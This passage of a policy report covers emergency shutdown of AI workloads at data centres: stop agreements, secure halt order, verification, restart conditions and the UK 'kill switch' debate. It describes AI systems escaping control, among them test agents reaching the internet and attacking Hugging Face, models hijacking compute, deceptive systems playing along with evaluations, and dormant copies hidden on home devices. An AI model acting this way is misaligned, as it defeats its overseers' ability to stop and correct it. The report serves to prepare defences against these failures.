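CME chose not to switch to its backup site near New York because it expected a short outage based on the information it had. The switch would have been easy for customers, who would not have had to change their settings (CME Group, *Disaster Recovery Scenarios*), but it was a complex operation for CME itself (Carrier Management, 2025). CME therefore had a reason to wait, and the trading halt lasted more than ten hours.

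CyrusOne acknowledged human error in preparing the towers but said it had taken "extensive and decisive steps" to restore cooling. CME said the first repairs had made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail. Both statements appear in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). According to Carrier Management, the confidential report supports CME's account of the repairs.

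The property firm JLL may also have been involved, as CyrusOne outsources the running of about 50 North American data centres to it. It is unclear from published accounts whether Aurora was one of them, but the arrangement shows that a landlord's managers may rely on contractors to operate its equipment.

CyrusOne said the building never lost power. A tenant watching only its power supply would have seen nothing wrong while temperatures inside rose above 38°C. Tenants therefore need temperature and chiller readings as well as electrical ones. They need to receive these directly because a landlord's notice can come late, as it did for Cloudflare.

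Waiting on another company's forecast is a danger at AI sites, as it was at Aurora. If the control plane at the example site failed during an emergency, the cloud company might tell the developer that it expected to restore it in ten minutes. Unless the companies had agreed on a deadline beforehand, the developer could keep accepting new estimates for hours without asking for a power cut. The Aurora outage doesn't show how quickly a landlord could cut an AI site's power, because everyone there wanted the computers to stay on.

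The aftermath also shows why landlords are cautious. Goldman Sachs paused a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne, and Energy Connects reports that many data-centre leases let tenants leave after recurring outages. A landlord deciding whether to trust an unexpected call from an AI developer would weigh the risk of losing tenants and delayed financing, as well as a month's service credits.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

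In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that the companies that supply computing power, which sit between landlord and AI developer, should do more to help governments oversee AI. These companies would secure the systems they host, keep records of their customers, verify what those customers do, and enforce the rules when a customer breaks them.

In the matrix for the example site, the cloud company can end one job without turning off the building, which supports the practical part of this argument. Heim and colleagues also argue that providers can often do much of the checking without reading the customer's data.

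Customers have good reasons to keep their work secret. In a CoreWeave contract quoted in Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts*, the company promises not to access customer data except to provide the service or as the law requires. Such a promise would probably allow the company to count chips and hours, but probably not to read a model's conversations to check for danger unless a law required it or the customer agreed. Counting chips and hours best protects confidentiality, but it may miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't change how many chips a model uses.

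Wrongful shutdown is a more serious objection. Suppose a cloud company checks 1,000 jobs, of which one is dangerous, using a test that always catches a dangerous job but also flags 1% of harmless ones. If the company automatically stopped every flagged job, it would stop the dangerous one and about ten harmless ones, one of which might be answering questions for a hospital. The company should therefore call the developer urgently when a job is flagged, and stop the job immediately only if there is other evidence of danger or the developer does not respond in time.

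A shutdown by a cloud company puts other customers at less risk than one by a landlord, because the cloud company can normally end one customer's jobs and leave the rest running. Other customers could still be disrupted if the company misidentified the servers or had to isolate a shared part of the network. This is another reason to keep high-risk workloads on their own group of servers.

The proposal depends on the cloud company being willing to act against a customer that may provide much of its income. It also offers little independent oversight at an owner-operated site, where the AI developer supplies its own computing power. A developer might move its work to a provider or country with weaker rules, and Heim and colleagues accept that international coordination would be needed.

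The cloud company is better suited to carrying out a shutdown than to deciding on one alone. It has the most precise controls, but the developer usually knows more about the model, and a public authority has a better claim to act for people outside the contract. Statutory powers can override a company's refusal to shut down a workload, but most emergencies would start with a phone call between companies, so their contracts should specify what happens next.

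### Model clauses for a stop

All three companies at the example site should sign the same stop agreement, because the lease and the cloud contract each leave one of them out. The industry already uses three-party agreements, such as Cipher's *Recognition Agreement* (2025) between a landlord in Texas, its tenant Fluidstack, and Google. A similar agreement involving TeraWulf covers Google-owned equipment in the tenant's space. A landlord and an AI developer could use the same kind of document to agree on an emergency stop.

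The clauses below are in plain words, and lawyers would have to adapt them to local law.

1. **Named authority.** "Each company will list the jobs whose holders may demand a stop, and someone on the list will be on duty at all times. The landlord and the cloud company will act on a genuine demand without first asking whether it is justified. The developer may demand a stop only for its own workload." The list should name jobs rather than people, since staff change and leases can move between companies. A 2026 filing by Applied Digital describes an assignment agreement and new guarantees for two other CoreWeave leases at Ellendale. The stop agreement should bind any company that takes over a lease.

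2. **Time limit.** "The cloud company has 10 minutes to end the job and confirm that it has stopped. If it does not, the landlord has another 10 minutes to open the breakers supplying that job. A promise that a repair is nearly finished does not extend either limit." If the job's servers are in two sections, the landlord has to open only four breakers, so 10 minutes leaves some time to check the demand. The total of 20 minutes is much shorter than the 69 minutes in the earlier example, but preventing the theft of model weights still requires an automatic limit on outgoing traffic.

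3. **Second channel.** "The developer may contact the landlord directly, using a phone or radio link that works without the site's power or network. The landlord will call back on a number kept on paper and ask for a code. Formal written notice can follow later." The code protects against someone imitating a manager's voice to shut down the site. Nobody should store it on a computer connected to the network, where an intruder or a misbehaving AI system could find it.

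4. **Shared sensor data.** "The landlord will give the cloud company and the developer live, read-only data on breaker positions, rack power, temperatures and the source of the power. The cloud company will give the landlord a current map of which breakers supply each stop group, and will keep the developer's workload within its group." The map could use numbers instead of customers' names. An electrician told to stop group 3 could then find the right breakers without learning whose model they supply. If the control plane moves a job to other servers, the map has to change at the same time.

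5. **Good-faith indemnity.** "The developer will cover the losses of a company that stops the workload on a genuine demand, even if the alarm later proves false. The same protection applies without a demand if a reasonable person would have seen an immediate danger to people. It does not cover carelessness, sabotage or a stop used to win a commercial dispute." A day-long stop of the whole example site would cost $960,000 in computing time alone, so the developer should have insurance or a deposit to support the promise. The cloud company's contracts with its other customers also need to permit such a stop, because the indemnity would pay for their losses but would not prevent them from suing.

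## Choosing how far to stop, securing the halted system and restarting it

The stop agreement lets the developer demand a stop, but whoever makes the demand still has to say how much to stop. Ending one customer's job at the example site idles some of the racks. Cutting the power stops every customer's workloads in the building and erases the servers' memory.

### Options short of a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was an early attempt to match the response to the problem. It adapts the methods that security teams use for computer break-ins and groups a developer's options into five categories: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its features, banning certain uses, and shutting it down. Shutdown can mean withdrawing the model from the market, disconnecting its power, destroying it, or forbidding its return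 until an independent review. The framework works only where the developer controls access to the model, because nobody can recall weights that the public has already downloaded.

Most of these options are milder than any of the five levels of stop. A cap on prompts per hour, for example, barely affects someone chatting with a model but can keep an automated system that sends thousands from working properly. O'Brien and colleagues want milder options available because people come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. A company may hesitate much longer to withdraw a model that hospitals use. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to agree on fallbacks with such customers in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

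Later frameworks also use graded responses. NVIDIA's, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes reducing access to a model, returning to an earlier version and withdrawing it altogether. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also distinguishes accidents from adversaries. If several AI systems are reacting to one another too fast for anyone to follow, an automatic circuit breaker can separate them and reset quickly. If a system is working against its operators, people should authorise each measure and keep it in place until they have verified that the system is safe, because a quick reset would restore the system's access to its servers.

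### Four situations

The table applies the five levels to four situations at the example site. The speeds assume that the controls work.

| Situation | Stop to choose | Speed | Harm to dependent users | Lost work | Lost evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty release | Refuse requests to the new version, then end its jobs | Minutes | Low if the old version is sound | Little | Little if staff keep a copy of the faulty version |
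| Misuse by one customer | Refuse that customer's requests and end its jobs | Seconds to minutes | Confined to that customer | The customer's unsaved work | Little if staff save the logs before closing the account |
| Stolen credentials | Isolate the network and revoke the credentials | Seconds to minutes | High unless other sites take over | Little, since training can continue | Little while the servers stay on |
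| System outside its operators' control | Isolate the network, then carry out a secure halt | Seconds to minutes to isolate, up to hours for the rest | High, possibly for weeks | Everything since the last trusted checkpoint | Most of what is in memory |

After a faulty release, the developer can usually send requests to the previous version, so users lose little except the new features. This helps only if the older version lacks the same fault. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power, and its developer also keeps the earlier models offline until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

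Stopping only the servers that a customer is misusing costs much less than stopping the whole site. If a customer misuses a model on 500 of the example site's 2,500 servers, a narrow stop interrupts $8,000 of computing an hour instead of $40,000. But the developer must be able to tell its users apart. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case where this was not possible. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A developer that cannot identify the accounts behind a misuse campaign faces a similar problem, although it could first limit how many requests anyone can make.

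When an intruder with stolen credentials could reach model weights, staff should isolate the network at once and revoke the credentials at every site that accepts them. O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes let an intruder carry on to find out who it is and how to keep it out, but waiting is a poor choice here because a 2-terabyte model can leave the example site in 160 seconds. Staff should leave the servers on, since the memory may contain the intruder's programs. Keeping trusted customers connected is also risky. In another of the invented cases, a developer considers doing this for its approved customers but decides that the attackers could break into their accounts.

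A system outside its operators' control may work around a partial stop. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking ability found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts through tools such as a web browser. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face shut the attackers out before anyone had identified them, and OpenAI took another four days to work out that its own test was responsible. A victim can block the traffic but cannot end jobs on someone else's servers. According to Perez, the agents communicated through a shared repository of software components that they were supposed only to read. Isolating such a system therefore means cutting its internal channels as well as its internet connection.

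Perez lists six places to halt an agent: the model, the connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. If staff stop only the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has received. If they stop only the program, someone can restart it on another server. Halting the agent at any of these places does not undo messages already sent or payments already made.

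An automatic trigger can save time, but how much depends on which answers it counts. In the story of the hijacked requests, about 15% of the model's answers are unrelated to the question between 1 am and 2 am, rising to about 30% over the next hour. An automatic limit cuts off most users when users mark 3% of answers unsatisfactory. People see only about a tenth of the bad answers, because the rest go to other programs. If the limit counts all answers, users can mark at most 1.5% of them in the first hour, and the limit will not trip until around 3 am. If it counts only the answers that people read, it will trip almost immediately. The leader of the night shift then orders a full shutdown without waking the chief executive. Every operator should allow shift leaders to do this.

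### What remains when the power is off

A power cut ends the computation, but most of what someone would need to resume it survives.

- **Weights and checkpoints.** Storage usually holds the finished weights and may hold several checkpoints from the same run.
- **Copies at other sites.** The developer's service also runs at East and West. Backups and engineers' test machines may hold further copies.
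- **Decryption keys.** Operators commonly encrypt stored files and keep the keys on a separate key server, which gives them to any approved machine that asks. After a restart, a server can collect its keys again without human help.
- **Logs.** Entries on disk or in another building usually survive, although Perez warns that a power cut can destroy or corrupt logs.

The control plane's instructions survive too, so jobs may restart themselves.

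### The order of a secure halt

Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found that none specifies the order of steps for a stop. The order below is based on what survives a power cut, and it assumes that staff have already isolated the network. If they cannot isolate it, and the system is sending out weights or attacking someone, they should cut the power and accept the loss of evidence.

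1. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the logs, the list of running jobs and the memory of a few servers to a machine that the workload cannot reach. They also record a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The chips in one eight-chip H100 server hold 640 gigabytes, which takes 51 seconds to copy over a 100-gigabit link. Copying the chip memory of all 2,500 servers over that link would take about 36 hours, so the developer should decide beforehand which servers matter most. A time limit of five minutes would prevent this step from becoming a reason to delay.
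2. **Withdraw the decryption keys.** Staff disable the keys for the model at every site but do not destroy them, because investigators will need to read the weights. A running server may already have its key in memory, so this step does not end a job. It prevents the server from reading the files after a restart.
3. **Isolate the storage.** Staff disconnect the disks that hold the weights, checkpoints and logs, so that nobody can copy or delete them over the network. Jobs may fail when their storage disappears, and the control plane could restart them at East or West. If it has that ability, staff should disable automatic restart first.
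4. **Disable automatic restart.** Staff change the desired state and latch the stop in every control plane, and set the servers to stay off when power returns. Then they end the jobs and cut the power, including the batteries and generators.
5. **Seal or guard the equipment.** The landlord and the developer each put a padlock on every open breaker, so that neither can restore power alone. Numbered seals on the racks and disks show whether anyone has opened them. Seals provide evidence of tampering but do not prevent it, so the halls also need guards or cameras.

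Withdrawing the keys protects only encrypted files that depend on them. A thief who has already copied the decrypted weights, or an engineer with an unencrypted backup, can still run the model.

### Confirming that the site is off

Outsiders, such as regulators or other governments, may not believe the three companies when they say the workload is off. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how countries could check one another's data centres, assuming that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They consider unplugging either a whole site or only some of its chips in an emergency.

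If the operator unplugs the whole site, an outsider can check the site's power draw without going in, provided they know about any on-site generation. Scher and Thiergart suggest thermal imaging as another check. If the operator unplugs only the AI chips, cameras or inspectors can confirm it, and chips that have been taken out of the racks are plainly not running. Power and cooling data may be enough if the AI chips' needs differ sufficiently from those of the other computers.

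Scher and Thiergart advise against housing AI alongside important non-AI computing, because cutting power to the building would harm people who have nothing to do with the AI. At the example site, they could be patients of a hospital whose records are stored in the next row. Separate halls with their own breakers and meters would solve much of the problem without requiring separate buildings.

Mixed use also makes a partial halt harder to confirm. A 2-terabyte model fits in the memory of four eight-chip H100 servers, which together draw roughly 40 kW. If 5 MW of other computing stays on, those four servers add less than 1% to the load. Even with everything else off, a main meter with an error of 1% of its 30 MW range could miss them. Cooling data could miss them too. If the full 24 MW of heat from the computers warms the cooling water by 10°C, 40 kW at the same flow warms it by less than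 0.02°C. Building-level readings can show that a large training run has stopped, but ruling out a few busy servers requires meters on each row.

Inspectors who check only a sample of servers can also miss some that are still running. If 25 of the 2,500 servers are running, a random sample of 300 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If only four are running, the chance falls to 40%, and inspectors would have to check about 1,320 servers to raise it to 95%. After a whole-site halt, they can instead check that all 20 breakers are open and locked, test for voltage at the racks, and look for batteries or extra cables downstream of the breakers.

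A dishonest operator might also move the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes chips hidden among other servers, kept in rooms that supposedly contain none, or moved during an inspection to places inspectors will not visit again. Cameras in the other rooms and checks on everything that leaves the site make this harder. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would more likely install their own cameras than rely on the operator's. Inspectors should also match serial numbers against the list of installed chips.

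### When copies exist elsewhere

Even a perfect inspection of the example site cannot show whether a copy is running in another country. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write that shutting down an AI system is "relatively technically straightforward" if it is confined to data centres. Once it has spread widely to other machines, such as personal computers, they consider it unclear whether a shutdown is technically feasible.

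The options are worse once a system has spread. Barnett and colleagues suggest research into turning off parts of the electricity grid, using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, and deploying cyberweapons against the infected machines. The copies would first have to be found, perhaps through their internet addresses, and the researchers say this could be "effectively impossible". Limiting the spread beforehand is easier, for instance by having cloud companies and payment services check that their customers are real people.

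These judgements come from a short paper's appendix and are not based on experiments. The optimistic half concerns only the engineering. At Strasbourg, everyone involved wanted the power off, but making one burning site electrically safe still took an hour and a half after the order. The pessimistic half depends on the model's size. Storing a trillion-weight model in the graphics memory of home computers, at 24 gigabytes each, would take 84 machines, and they would run it slowly over ordinary internet connections. Compressing each weight to half a byte would reduce the number to 21, and a small model would need only one.

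A copy can also lie dormant. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that has split its weights among many home devices, with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model once the authorities relax their controls. Such a copy would make an early restart dangerous, although nobody has reported a case and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the reassembled model might be extremely slow.

For the example site, the record of outgoing traffic is the best evidence of confinement. Investigators should look for slow leaks as well as sudden ones. Sending out 2 terabytes at 10 megabits a second, a rate that would be barely noticeable on a 100-gigabit connection, takes about 18 and a half days. Network records that go back only a week could miss most of the transfer.

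### Conditions for a restart

A halted site loses $960,000 of computing a day at the prices assumed earlier, so pressure to restart begins immediately. O'Brien and colleagues suggest exempting such halts from the uptime guarantees in service contracts, so that penalties do not push a developer to restart a dangerous model. The companies at the example site could also restart other customers' jobs while keeping the affected workload off, provided those jobs run on separate servers and the investigators have cleared them. Four conditions should apply to the affected workload itself.

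Before restarting a halted system, staff need to find the cause of the incident, because it determines which checkpoint is safe to use. If a training run went wrong five days before anyone noticed, the latest checkpoint contains the problem, and going back five days would discard $4.8 million of computing if the run occupied the whole site. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends reviews that do not assign blame, because people closest to an incident are then more likely to be honest about it. If staff never find the cause, the developer may have to retire the model.

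Before restarting a halted system, engineers should reproduce the fault on an isolated copy and then show that the repair removes it. If the fault appeared once in every 1,000 requests and the repair changed nothing, 3,000 similar requests would all succeed only about 5% of the time, so a clean run is good evidence that the repair worked. The test is much weaker evidence for a model that can recognise when engineers are testing it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a deceptive system might "play along" until the evaluation is over, and recommend testing by outside experts as well. If a system has exceeded its safeguards and caused losses, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also requires its operators to audit everything it did in that period and validate the new safeguards against the abilities it has shown. If the normal shutdown failed during the incident,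 they should also repair it before redeploying the system.

**Two parties should approve a restart.** Stopping should be easier than restarting. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord to halt the work, and O'Brien and colleagues offer this as a model for AI companies. For restarts, they point to the COVID-19 vaccine trials. The company or an independent safety board could pause a trial when a participant fell ill, but the board then investigated and regulators reviewed its recommendation. AstraZeneca needed regulators in five countries to agree before it could continue one of its trials. A process like this would be cumbersome after a faulty chatbot update, when a second team inside the developer could approve the restart. After a loss of control, the second approval should come from someone who loses no money while the site is off.

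**Power and access return in stages.** At the example site, the sequence could be as follows.

1. Cooling, monitoring and the stop controls come on, and staff test them while the servers are still off.
2. One of the ten sections starts with freshly installed software and no outside connection. Staff check that no old job reappears.
3. The two approving parties release the keys for one copy of the model, and engineers test it.
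4. That copy answers 60 requests a second for a day, 5% of the site's usual traffic.
5. The other copies and sections return a few at a time. If the fault reappears, staff halt the workload again and withdraw the keys.

Gruetzemacher proposes something similar, a "safe mode" in which systems run only for diagnosis until people have verified that the threat is gone.

Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026 also ended in stages. The government had pointed to a known way around the models' safeguards, so Anthropic trained a classifier, a separate model that screens requests, which blocked it. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Blocking the method that prompted the order is weaker evidence of safety than blocking methods that nobody had yet tried would be.

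## Carrying out a government shutdown order

The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 concerned who could use two models, so the company could comply entirely in software. A government might instead order a data centre to shut down a model or the whole building. At the example site, that order could go to a landlord who cannot tell which racks run the model, or to a developer who has no access to the breakers.

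### From the order to the appeal

Suppose the example site is in England, and at 2:00 am an official orders the shutdown of the developer's model there. The three companies would have to take six steps.

1. Authenticate the order. The person on shift uses the same call-back and code as for a demand under the stop agreement. The formal notice may go somewhere else. In June 2026 MPs changed the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that ministers can give a direction to a representative whom a company has appointed, and the company then counts as having received it (Hansard (2026) has the wording). If the representative is a law firm that opens at 9:00 am, a 2:00 am order could lose seven hours. Companies should therefore also register the control room's number. While staff wait for the code, they can take steps that are easy to undo, such as limiting outgoing traffic.
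2. Establish its scope. "Shut down" could mean any of the five levels of stop. The order should name the workload, the sites, the level and the evidence to keep. If it names only the building, staff need to ask whether it includes the storage and the cameras.
3. Identify who must act. The landlord needs the cloud company's map to find the right breakers, and the cloud company may want its own copy of the order before it ends a customer's job. The stop agreement could avoid this delay by treating an authenticated order to one company as a genuine demand on all three.
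4. Stop the workload and confirm that it is off. The cloud company changes the desired state and ends the job. If that fails, the landlord opens the breakers. The official needs readings from the row meters, not the utility's.
5. Report. Under the Bill, companies must notify the authorities of a cyber incident within 24 hours and report fully within 72, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. If the only logs are on servers that the order has turned off, staff will have little to report.
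6. Appeal while the workload stays off. A latched stop lets lawyers argue without anyone having to guard the restart command. Staff should record the wording of the order, the time of each action and the losses, in case a court awards compensation. They should also keep a checkpoint, because a court can restore the right to run a model but cannot restore lost training.

### What NC12 would have allowed

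Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a power to give such orders to the Bill, which updates Britain's cyber-security rules and extends them to large data centres. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored his proposal, new clause 12 (NC12). Most people came to know the clause as the "kill switch", the name used in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

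UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have allowed, but not required, regulations giving the Secretary of State, the minister in charge, a power to direct the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems in them. Even if Parliament had passed it, nobody could have used the power until ministers wrote those regulations, so the clause would have done less than its name suggests.

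The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant network was compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that it posed a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

That high threshold has two gaps. First, the AI system had to be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services, but a model in training usually has no users. If a half-trained model at the example site broke into a power company's network, it would not be an emergency on a literal reading of the clause, so the minister could not turn off the model or the building. Second, the compromise had to exist already, so evidence that a model was preparing an attack would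 not have been enough.

The clause required regulations to impose four kinds of preparatory duty on the operators of data centres used for AI, including those used for training.

| Duty in NC12 | What it could mean at the example site | What the clause left open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical infrastructure needed to comply | Labelled breakers for each stop group, and a tested way to disable the generators and isolate the batteries | How fast the stop must work, and whether anyone outside must be able to trigger it |
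| Secure communication channels for the minister | A phone or radio link that works without the site's power or network | Whether the channel reaches a person or the equipment itself |
| Regular emergency exercises | Staff receive a test order and carry it out on one section | How often, and whether any servers must actually go off |
| A review before restart, with incident reporting and measures to prevent a recurrence | Investigation, repair and a staged return of power | Who approves the restart, and how long the shutdown may last |

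Sobel told MPs that compliance would take only a small investment at "a handful of data centres". The size of the investment depends on which measures in the third column are required. A drawing, a phone and an annual drill are cheap, but remote control of every breaker, generator and battery is expensive. The duties also covered any data centre used to train, deploy or operate AI, and there are likely to be far more than a handful of those.

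Failing to meet these duties would have been an offence. The clause did not expressly make it an offence to disobey a shutdown direction, though the regulations could have done so. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing an offence or was about to, officials could themselves have closed the premises or turned off the systems. At the example site, they would have needed the landlord's electricians to make the building safe.

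The text gives an operator the right to apply to the High Court for relief only when officials use their enforcement powers, although Sobel said that any operator served with a direction would have that right immediately. On such an application, the court could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, or order compensation. An operator that obeyed at once would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review, which challenges the lawfulness of a decision, and so might have had a weaker claim to compensation than one that waited for officials to arrive.

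The minister would also have had to report to Parliament within seven days of a direction and try to arrange a debate in each House. Seven days of computing at the example site is worth $6.7 million at the prices assumed earlier.

### The government's answer in June

MPs debated NC12 on 16 June 2026, but Sobel did not push it to a vote. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responding, said the Bill already let the Secretary of State direct regulated organisations when a compromise of their networks, "or the threat of it", created a national security risk. A direction could, for instance, require an organisation to stop using and isolate an AI model.

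This power would be easier to use than NC12's, because a threat is enough and the risk need not be catastrophic. But as Narayan described it, the power concerns organisations whose own networks are compromised. If a model at the example site attacked a hospital while the site's own equipment worked normally, the minister could tell the hospital to isolate its systems. It is much less clear whether the minister could tell the landlord or the cloud company to turn off the model. NC12 would have covered that case if the model had enough British users, because it included compromises of other organisations' networks.

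It is also unclear whether the AI developer would be a regulated organisation. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the Bill's term "relevant digital service" includes large language models and chatbots.

### The Lords version and the government's rejection

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled a new version of Sobel's clause in August (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). The new version extended the preparation duties to "AI providers", meaning those who deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, and set a maximum penalty of two years in prison for neglecting those duties.

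At the example site, the landlord and the developer would both have had duties. The cloud company runs the control plane and can stop one job without disturbing the others, but it might have had no duties unless the regulations or the courts treated it as operating the data centre too.

The new version partly closed the training gap. An emergency could now arise from any AI system "operating from data centres", which probably includes one in training. But the minister could order the shutdown of an AI system only if it was deployed on a substantial scale. To stop a dangerous training run, the minister would have had to turn off the whole data centre, including every other customer's work.

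The redrafting also introduced an error in the provision on going to court. Clement-Jones inserted a subsection on penalties without renumbering the references after it, so the duty to tell operators of their right to apply to the High Court referred to the prison terms instead of the enforcement powers. A later draft could easily correct this, but if the error stayed in an emergency power, lawyers could argue over it while a site was shut down.

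*Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 3 September that supporters called the proposal a "vital safety net". The next day, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

A week later the government rejected the kill switch. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The BBC said the clause could still go forward but was unlikely to become law.

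If a British shutdown order is pointless because the model remains available abroad, as the government argues, then so is the government's own alternative, a direction to stop using and isolate the model. Ministers evidently think such directions have some use, so their disagreement with Sobel and Clement-Jones is narrower than the Cabinet Office's statement suggests. They disagree about whether the law should explicitly mention shutting down data centres and require data centres to prepare for it.

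On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber-security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is more hostile, describing very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The accounts differ over how far the power reaches, but both describe a power to investigate, and neither mentions a duty on data centres to be able to shut down.

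The Bill passed the Commons on 16 June. The UK Parliament's official page for it, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, lists a second reading in the Lords on 14 July and committee sittings on 1 and 3 September. The government was still tabling amendments on 19 October, so none of these powers was law by then. An operator should check that page for royal assent, the final step, and read the final text before writing any of these powers into a site's procedures.

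### California, New York and the European Union

In 2024, two years before NC12, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability for some AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled.

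SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. At the example site, this duty would have fallen on the cloud company, which is the company most likely to fall outside the British clauses.

But the example site would have been too small to count as a cluster under the bill, which required a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ at the precision commonly used for training, so 20,000 of them reach 2 × 10¹⁹, a fifth of the threshold. At 40% of that speed, they could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. The site could therefore have trained a covered model in under five months, and the cloud company would have had no duty to be able to stop it, although the developer's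 own duty would have applied. Newsom made a related criticism in his veto message, saying that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

The laws that followed ask less of the companies that run buildings and servers.

| Law | Status | Duties on developers | Duties on facilities to be able to stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework; developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | None |
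| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | None |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in | High-risk systems need a "stop" button or a similar procedure; developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks | None, though those developers must protect their models' physical infrastructure from cyber-attack |

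The European stop button is for the person overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, and it must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". A software command could meet that requirement, which was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, to December 2027 at the latest for many systems, so a supplier needs to check which date now applies to its product. The Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. That could take the model off the European market while the servers in the example site kept training its successor.

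A data-centre landlord could comply with all three laws without having a drawing of its electrical isolation points. The American order to Anthropic shows that a government may still be able to force a model's withdrawal, but complying with that order required no electrical work.

### A last resort prepared in advance

Sobel argued for NC12 on grounds of precedent and preparation. He pointed out that the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives the British government wide powers in extreme emergencies. An emergency regulation can authorise a shutdown within hours, but the night shift must already be trained and have a map of which breakers feed which customer.

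At the example site, the stop agreement cut the time needed for a stop from 69 minutes to 20. Without the agreement, an official who did not know the site would probably take more than 69 minutes, because they would first have to find the right company.

Most of that improvement comes from the duties in the table above, and little from the minister's power. A developer could use the same breakers, radio link and drills to stop its own model without a minister's order. If the government dislikes the phrase "kill switch", Parliament could require the preparation without granting the power and lose little of the improvement.

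### Models that remain available abroad

Hale (2026) asks in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* whether a kill switch is even possible. The answer depends on where the model runs. Suppose the developer's other two sites, East and West, are in the United States. If staff at the example site obey a British order and shut down only their own copies, the American sites take over the traffic and British users get answers as before.

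Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the same BBC report, went further, saying that switching off access in an emergency would do little to protect anyone from superintelligent systems built in the United States. He is probably right about such systems, but a shutdown can work against dangers that depend on particular machines. If agents on the example site's servers are attacking a hospital, turning off those servers ends that attack unless copies are running elsewhere. If the site is shut down during a dangerous training run that uses all 20,000 chips, someone would need a checkpoint and thousands of free chips abroad to continue the run. A British order is therefore useful against workloads running in Britain, but does almost nothing about overseas services that Britons use.

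This leaves Britain dependent on decisions made in other countries. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the argument that the country also needs to rely less on foreign technology. In the NC12 debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, gave the example of the American decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 (*Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, Westminster Brief, 2026). The US government could turn off the model for British users, and the British government had no comparable control over it.

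### Buildings that others depend on

An order to turn off the whole example site would also stop the work of customers unconnected to the emergency. If one of them stores a hospital's records, the order could disrupt an essential service, which is among the harms NC12 was meant to prevent.

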